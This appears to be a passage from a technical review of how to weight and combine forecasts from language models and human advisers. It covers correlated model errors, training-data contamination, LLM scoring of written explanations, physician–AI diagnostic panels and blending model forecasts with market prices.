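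*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to give the same wrong answers if they shared a developer or architecture, or if they were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, even after accounting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. A panel of the highest-scoring models may therefore make unusually similar mistakes.

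Choosing models from different families may not reduce shared errors. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), pairs with a shared pre-training lineage exceeded the level expected from independent errors by 10.3 percentage points, and pairs without a shared lineage exceeded it by 11.6. An aggregator with scored answers can measure shared errors directly instead of inferring them from which company made each model.

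*Hidden Clones* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a group is worth. If n models' errors all have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between models is 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes and 15 are equivalent to 1.9, and adding more models can never bring the total above two. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three trading signals from language models had a correlation of 0.96, which made them equivalent to only 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, while the majority of three independent signals that were individually as accurate would have been right 64.9% of the time.

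Shared errors also put a ceiling on accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses equally accurate models whose errors depend partly on a common hidden factor. As the number of models grows, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − accuracy) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine each model's errors. For models that are right 80% of the time with ρ at 0.5, the error rate falls from 20% for one model to about 12% for an unlimited number. If the errors were independent, it would fall to zero.

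When models differ a lot in skill, relying on the one with the best track record can work better than voting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested groups of five models on ten benchmarks. The average member answered 65.5% of questions correctly, and choosing the most common answer raised this to 78.1%. The best member reached 84.7%. It was picked using a separate half of the questions, so this is a fair test of selecting by past performance.

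Human forecasters give the opposite result. In the economic forecasts that Mannes and colleagues studied, following the person with the best record was worse than averaging everyone's forecasts. Economists have short records and similar skill, so luck often decides who comes first. The best model on a benchmark is much easier to find, because models have long records there and often differ greatly in skill.

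### Why accuracy alone is a poor guide

Leading models are harder to rank on forecasting questions, where their scores are often close. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) asked which forecasts a user should collect when limited to five per question. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open model with extra training in forecasting. All five had the same research material for 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament.

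The researchers scored all 101 possible teams of five forecasts that included no more than three from any one model. On their scale, a forecast of 50% earns 0 points and a perfect forecast earns 100. The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi.

Aitchison and colleagues then excluded one model at a time and looked for the best team without it. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best team's score by about 1.7 points, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own. Excluding the specially trained model lowered the score by about 0.6 points. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other.

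This measure resembles Budescu and Chen's contribution score, except that the rest of the team can change when a member leaves. The five models varied a great deal in their value to the team, but weights based on each model's own score would have been nearly equal because those scores were within a few points of one another.

The same pattern appeared when Aitchison and colleagues mixed three models in any proportion. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7 points. The best mixture gave that model 56% of the weight, Gemini 26% and GPT-5 18%.

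Aitchison and colleagues used the same 113 questions to choose the best team and to score it, so these results are in-sample. They report no margins of error, and they trust the ranking of contributions more than the exact sizes. Even the ranking needs to be tested on new questions, because one or two surprising outcomes could have favoured whichever model differed most from the others.

A model that differs from the rest helps a panel only if it is also accurate enough. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) simulated a main model and a second model sharing 24 votes. When the two were equally accurate, even giving the second model 18 votes raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. The benefit shrank as the second model became less accurate, and the more votes it had, the smaller the accuracy gap at which it did harm. Most of the harm came from contested questions, where a few scattered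 votes could overturn a narrow lead.

### What a fitted combination rewards

Douven examined the weights in the logistic regression that beat the plain average of his 15 models. The size of a model's weight was correlated with how independent its errors were (0.48) but had almost no relationship with its accuracy rank (−0.08), so the regression did not simply give the most weight to the most accurate models.

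Nine of the 15 models had negative weights, so a higher forecast from any of those nine lowered the combined forecast. As in Bates and Granger's formula, a model can be useful because its mistakes indicate those of the others.

Douven concludes that the regression exploits differences between the models' errors and doesn't merely pick out the experts, but the evidence for this is thin. With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The regression also beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 test questions, so its better overall score came from large gains on a minority of questions.

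Much of that better score could have come from caution alone, because answering 50% every time would have achieved almost nine-tenths of the improvement.

Douven also had a computer search for short formulas that imitate his neural network. The simplest useful one subtracts Claude Haiku's forecast from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference to a probability with the logistic function. It scored 0.243 on the test questions, nearly as good as the regression's 0.241. He thinks this suggests that a few complementary models provide most of the benefit.

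But the difference between two probabilities always lies between −1 and 1, so the formula always gives a forecast between 27% and 73%. Its good score may come more from that narrow range than from anything about Gemini and Haiku. About half of the test questions were also in the training data for the network that the formula approximates.

### Track records that reward memory

A language model may already have read about the outcome of an event that happened before its training data ended, a problem that rarely affects human forecasters. Douven found that models were right 5 to 26 percentage points more often on questions about such events than on questions about later ones.

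Testing models on questions whose outcomes they could have seen in training can change which models appear to deserve weight. On Douven's original 208 questions, many of which had this problem for some models, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second and the small model Llama 3.1 8B ranked fourteenth. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, Opus ranked ninth and Llama sixth. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.53. Luck explains some of the difference, because 94 questions are too few to rank 15 models reliably.

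The gap between groups of models also shrank. On the original questions, the average of the five small models had a Brier score 36% worse than that of the ten larger ones, but on the later questions it was only 9% worse. Weights based on the original questions would therefore have favoured the larger models partly for memorised information.

Douven's own regression had this handicap because its weights came from the older questions. Exam benchmarks such as MMLU carry a similar risk. MMLU has been public for years, so a high score may reflect memorized answers, and weights based on it could be wrong for questions that no model has seen.

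The safest seed questions for a language model are those whose answers became known after its training data ended. A newly released model has not yet answered any such questions, so the aggregator may have to wait weeks or months before the model's track record is informative.

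## AI systems that weigh human advice

Most people have far fewer scored answers than a language model, so an AI system that combines human advice often has little to base performance weights on. But people often explain their answers, and a language model can easily read thousands of explanations. In June 2026, Karvetski and colleagues tested whether the explanations show whom to trust.

### Scoring written explanations

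The researchers used 55,463 explanations from the Good Judgment Project. Each was a forecaster's first explanation on a yes-or-no question and had at least ten words. They listed 60 features that an explanation might have, such as using past cases to estimate a probability, oversimplifying, or expressing extreme confidence. GPT-4o read each question, forecast and explanation, and scored every feature as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). This cost about $400 in total.

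A regression then combined these scores into a single quality score. A good match between the stated probability and the reasoning raised the score most, and extreme confidence lowered it most.

The researchers measured a single forecast's accuracy by comparing its Brier score with the Brier score of the median of the previous 11 forecasts. The table shows how well different kinds of information predicted accuracy when the researchers fitted the regression on one season and tested it on the next.

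| Information | Correlation with the accuracy of one forecast | Correlation with a person's accuracy over a season |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Average size of the person's updates | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Older methods of text analysis | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Length of explanation | 0.03 | 0.30 |

A track record is the best way to identify good forecasters, but when forecasters don't have one, their explanations are a useful substitute.

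GPT-4o may have learned the outcomes of these events in training, because they happened years before its training ended. Karvetski and colleagues checked this with a second set of forecasts, on questions that resolved in summer 2025, after its training data ended. The correlations were 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for people, only slightly below the 0.19 and 0.51 in the main analysis.

### Why the median is hard to beat

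The quality score is much better at identifying bad forecasts than excellent ones. When the researchers sorted forecasts into nine equal groups by quality score, the lowest group's Brier score was 0.13 worse than the crowd median's, and the third-lowest group's was 0.04 worse. Accuracy improved by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three.

A median already gives bad forecasts little influence. Suppose five people forecast 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 90%, and the last person's explanation is poor. Removing that forecast lowers the mean from 32% to 17.5%, but the median only from 20% to 17.5%.

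This helps explain why few selection rules beat the plain median of the first 30 forecasts on each question. Keeping only the forecasts with the best explanations helped little, although the quality score was the best predictor of a single forecast's accuracy. Choosing people by their previous accuracy or their average quality score worked better, but the average quality score included explanations they wrote later in the season, which a live system wouldn't have yet.

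Human ratings were not clearly better or worse than the AI scores. In the tournament, other forecasters rated 5,190 of the explanations for usefulness. Their ratings correlated with accuracy at only 0.07, against 0.23 for the quality score. These raters favoured long explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. In the 2025 data, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the quality score did (0.19 against 0.16), but were worse at identifying good forecasters (0.33 against 0.46).

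Advisers might also learn to write explanations that score well without becoming more accurate. The tournament randomly assigned some newcomers to training in probability. Their explanations contained more statistical reasoning and more facts than those of untrained newcomers, but across three seasons the two groups were about equally accurate. Nobody in this study had a reason to tailor explanations to the scoring system, so the problem could be worse if explanations determined advisers' weights.

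### Panels of doctors and language models

An AI system can also combine human answers with its own. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues tested this on 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform for doctors. Physicians had given 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed the five most likely diagnoses for the same cases.

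The researchers first used a standard medical vocabulary to match different names for the same disease. They then gave each diagnosis one point for first place on an adviser's list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. They multiplied these points by the adviser's weight.

Suppose a model has a weight of 0.6 and a physician has 0.4. The model lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while the physician lists only the blood clot. Pneumonia gets 0.6 points and the blood clot gets 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 = 0.7, so the combined list puts the blood clot first.

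Zöller and colleagues set the weights on one-fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 50 different splits. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had answered only one or a few cases. Seniority would have been a poor substitute for individual track records, since senior doctors, doctors in specialist training and residents performed similarly.

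The five models combined outperformed 85% of the physicians on the cases those physicians had answered, but adding one physician to any single model still improved its results. Adding a model to a group of physicians also generally improved the group's results, even when it was the weakest model, which did worse alone than the average physician. Adding either of the two best models to a group helped more than adding another physician.

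The reason is that people and models often missed different diagnoses. The table shows how often each list lacked the correct diagnosis. The last column follows from the figures Zöller and colleagues report.

| Human side | Best model missed it | Human side missed it | Both missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 34% | 49% | 24% |
| Five physicians combined | 34% | 22% | 15% |

If the misses had been independent, both sides would have missed about 17% of cases in the first row and 7% in the second. Some cases were hard for everyone, but each side still correctly diagnosed many cases that the other missed. People and models also gave the same wrong diagnosis less often than two models did. Because there are tens of thousands of possible disorders, wrong votes tend to be spread across many diagnoses, while correct votes add up.

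These results may not hold for newer models, because the five models were already old when the study appeared in 2025 and stronger models make fewer mistakes for physicians to correct. The cases were also written and selected for teaching, so Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit on the improvement in a clinic.

*From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and an AI system each assessed a case independently, and the system then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. The system alone scored 90%. The difference between the system alone and the teams was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that human input improved on the AI's own answers.

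### When adding a person makes a ranking worse

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found a similar pattern in business forecasting. They had people and 20 language models predict which of 30 technology projects raising money on Kickstarter would raise the most. They gave people and models the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, and registered the forecasts before the outcomes were known.

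Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, for 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers shared the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects. The table shows how closely each ranking matched the amounts raised, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

| Ranking | Correlation with the outcome |
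|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Managers combined | 0.19 |
| Gemini and the best investor, equal weights | 0.67 |
| Gemini and GPT-5 Mini, equal weights | 0.77 |
| Three best models, equal weights | 0.69 |

Adding the best human to the best model lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. Combining two strong models raised it slightly, but the gain was not statistically significant.

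Thirty projects are too few to measure these differences precisely. Even the gap between Gemini and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063. The researchers also identified the best model and the best investor after seeing the outcomes, so luck probably raised both scores. When they repeated the test with 26 new projects and only the models, Gemini scored 0.63 and a version of GPT-5 scored 0.69. Somebody choosing a model in advance could easily have picked one that scored below 0.74.

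The five projects the managers ranked highest raised 85% as much money as the five most successful projects, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five. But one project raised more than a third of all the money, so this result depends heavily on identifying a few winners.

### Relative skill and shared judgement

Csaszar and colleagues combined people and models with equal weights, so better weights might seem to be the answer. Their figures suggest that weights would not have helped much here. If two standardised rankings have correlations of r₁ and r₂ with the outcome and r₁₂ with each other, their equal-weight average has a correlation with the outcome of

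(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2r₁₂)

Gemini scored 0.74 and the investor 0.45, so a combined score of 0.67 implies that r₁₂, the correlation between the two, was about 0.58. That is at the top of the range Csaszar and colleagues report for correlations between the investors and the leading models. The next table shows the combined score for the same investor accuracy but less agreement with Gemini.

| Correlation between the two rankings | Result with equal weights | Result with the best weights | Best weight for the investor |
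|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 32% |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 22% |
| 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 4% |

In the last row, Gemini's ranking already reflected most of what the investor knew, so even perfect weights would have left the result at 0.74. An equally skilled investor with more independent views would have improved the ranking under either scheme.

The medical panels differed in both respects. Individual physicians were closer to the models in skill, and a group of five physicians missed fewer diagnoses than the best model. The models' mistakes also overlapped more with one another than with the physicians' mistakes.

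An aggregator often can't calculate the best weight because it doesn't know how accurate one of the advisers is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when the aggregator can still be sure that adding this adviser will help. They write about a person using an AI of unknown quality, but the same mathematics applies to an AI using a person of unknown quality.

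Let δ be the smallest plausible covariance between the unknown adviser's forecasts and the truth, and let s be the share of variation in the known adviser's forecasts that is just noise. Some positive weight on the unknown adviser is guaranteed to help only if

largest plausible covariance of the two advisers' errors < δ × s

If δ is 0.5 and s is 40%, the limit is 0.20. If the known adviser improves until s is 10%, the limit falls to 0.05. The better the AI's own forecasts are, the more independent an untested person must be before the AI can safely give them weight. If the two advisers' errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, a small weight always helps, as long as δ is above zero.

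Byun and Wilder also compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models on 43 social science experiments. The human and model errors had a correlation of 0.22, and combining the model's forecasts with recalibrated human forecasts reduced the squared error by about 3%. Prompting the model to take a contrarian view made its own forecasts worse, but the reduction grew to 6% because its errors differed more from the human errors, with a correlation of −0.34.

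They report a much higher correlation of 0.96 on questions from ForecastBench, but that figure is hard to believe. In their data, the human forecasts have an average squared error of 0.514, about twice the error from answering 50% every time. Alur and colleagues report an error of about 0.145 for the general public's median forecast on the same benchmark.

### Combining a model with market prices

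Prediction market prices are a stronger source of human advice than most individuals, and they are easy to combine with a model's forecast. Alur and colleagues tested this combination with their AIA Forecaster on two sets of questions. They fitted nonnegative weights, summing to one, for the market and the model, and scored the result by leaving out one forecast at a time. The table gives the Brier scores.

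| Questions | AIA alone | Market alone | Combined | Weight on AIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from actively traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 33% |
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 87% |

On the first set, the market was more accurate than AIA, but combining them improved on the market by about 4%. The best weight for AIA is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 47%, but its exact value matters little here because nearly all the benefit came from including both sources. The Brier score is quadratic, so the scores for other weights can be calculated from the table, and equal weights would have scored about 0.107.

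On the second set, adding the market price did not help. This version of the AIA Forecaster apparently already had the price as an input. In a separate comparison on these questions, it scored 0.075 with the price and 0.085 without it, so the combination seems to have counted the price twice.

The same problem could affect any system that searches the web before giving its own view. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents forecast 104 football matches. Their probabilities had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by the betting market, and all four picked the same result in 92% of matches. Averaging their forecasts with the market's would have added little independent information. To get an independent AI opinion, an aggregator has to collect it before the AI sees what people think.

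The weights given to people and AI systems can also go out of date quickly. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), the best system had a Brier score of 0.179, well behind the human crowd's 0.149. A year later, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on a different set of questions, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. A weight that suited the earlier system would have given the later one far too little influence.

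### How language models treat advice

A formula set the weights in these combinations, but many AI systems put the advice in a prompt and let the language model weigh it. Alur and colleagues tested this on the 76 ForecastBench questions by giving a model the market price, with and without news search.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model without search, given the price | 0.103 |
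| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search, not given the price | 0.085 |
| Model with search, given the price | 0.075 |

Without search, the model was more accurate when given the market price, but it would have done better by copying the price, because it gave too much weight to its own poorly informed estimate. With search, the model was already more accurate than the market, and adding the price improved its accuracy further. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a language model can use good advice without detecting when the adviser is better informed.

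A language model can also give outliers too much influence, as Alur and colleagues found when they asked one to merge ten forecasts directly. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor instead searches for evidence on disputed points.

None of these experiments varied an adviser's title, stated confidence or track record while keeping the advice the same, so they don't show whether language models follow status when it conflicts with accuracy data. The existing methods would be easy to adapt. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* gave models the median forecast of a human crowd as new information, and a similar prompt could vary how it describes the forecast's source.

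Suppose a model's own forecast is 40% and an adviser says 80%. If the model moves to 50%, it has given the adviser a weight of 25%. A researcher could compare the weights the model gives to a professor with a poor record and a technician with a good one, then swap their titles. Repeating this over many questions would show how much each title affects the weight. The researcher would also need to vary the order of the advisers, to avoid mistaking a preference for the first answer for a preference for professors.

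### People with few scored answers

Performance weights can exclude newcomers, however good they are. Karvetski and colleagues' main comparison of selection rules included only people with at least five scored questions in the previous season and at least five usable explanations in the current one.

When they also removed these minimums and treated people without a record as average, the combined forecasts were generally less accurate. The researchers think this is because active forecasters tend to be better and occasional participants add noise. But an average weight would still be too low for an excellent newcomer, and the test doesn't show how many such people the minimums exclude.

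Zöller and colleagues handled short records differently, by using a shared weight. This kept every physician on the panel but gave an excellent diagnostician no more influence than a poor one. They say their study was not designed to test fairness. Neither study reports whether its way of handling short records affected some groups of people more than others.
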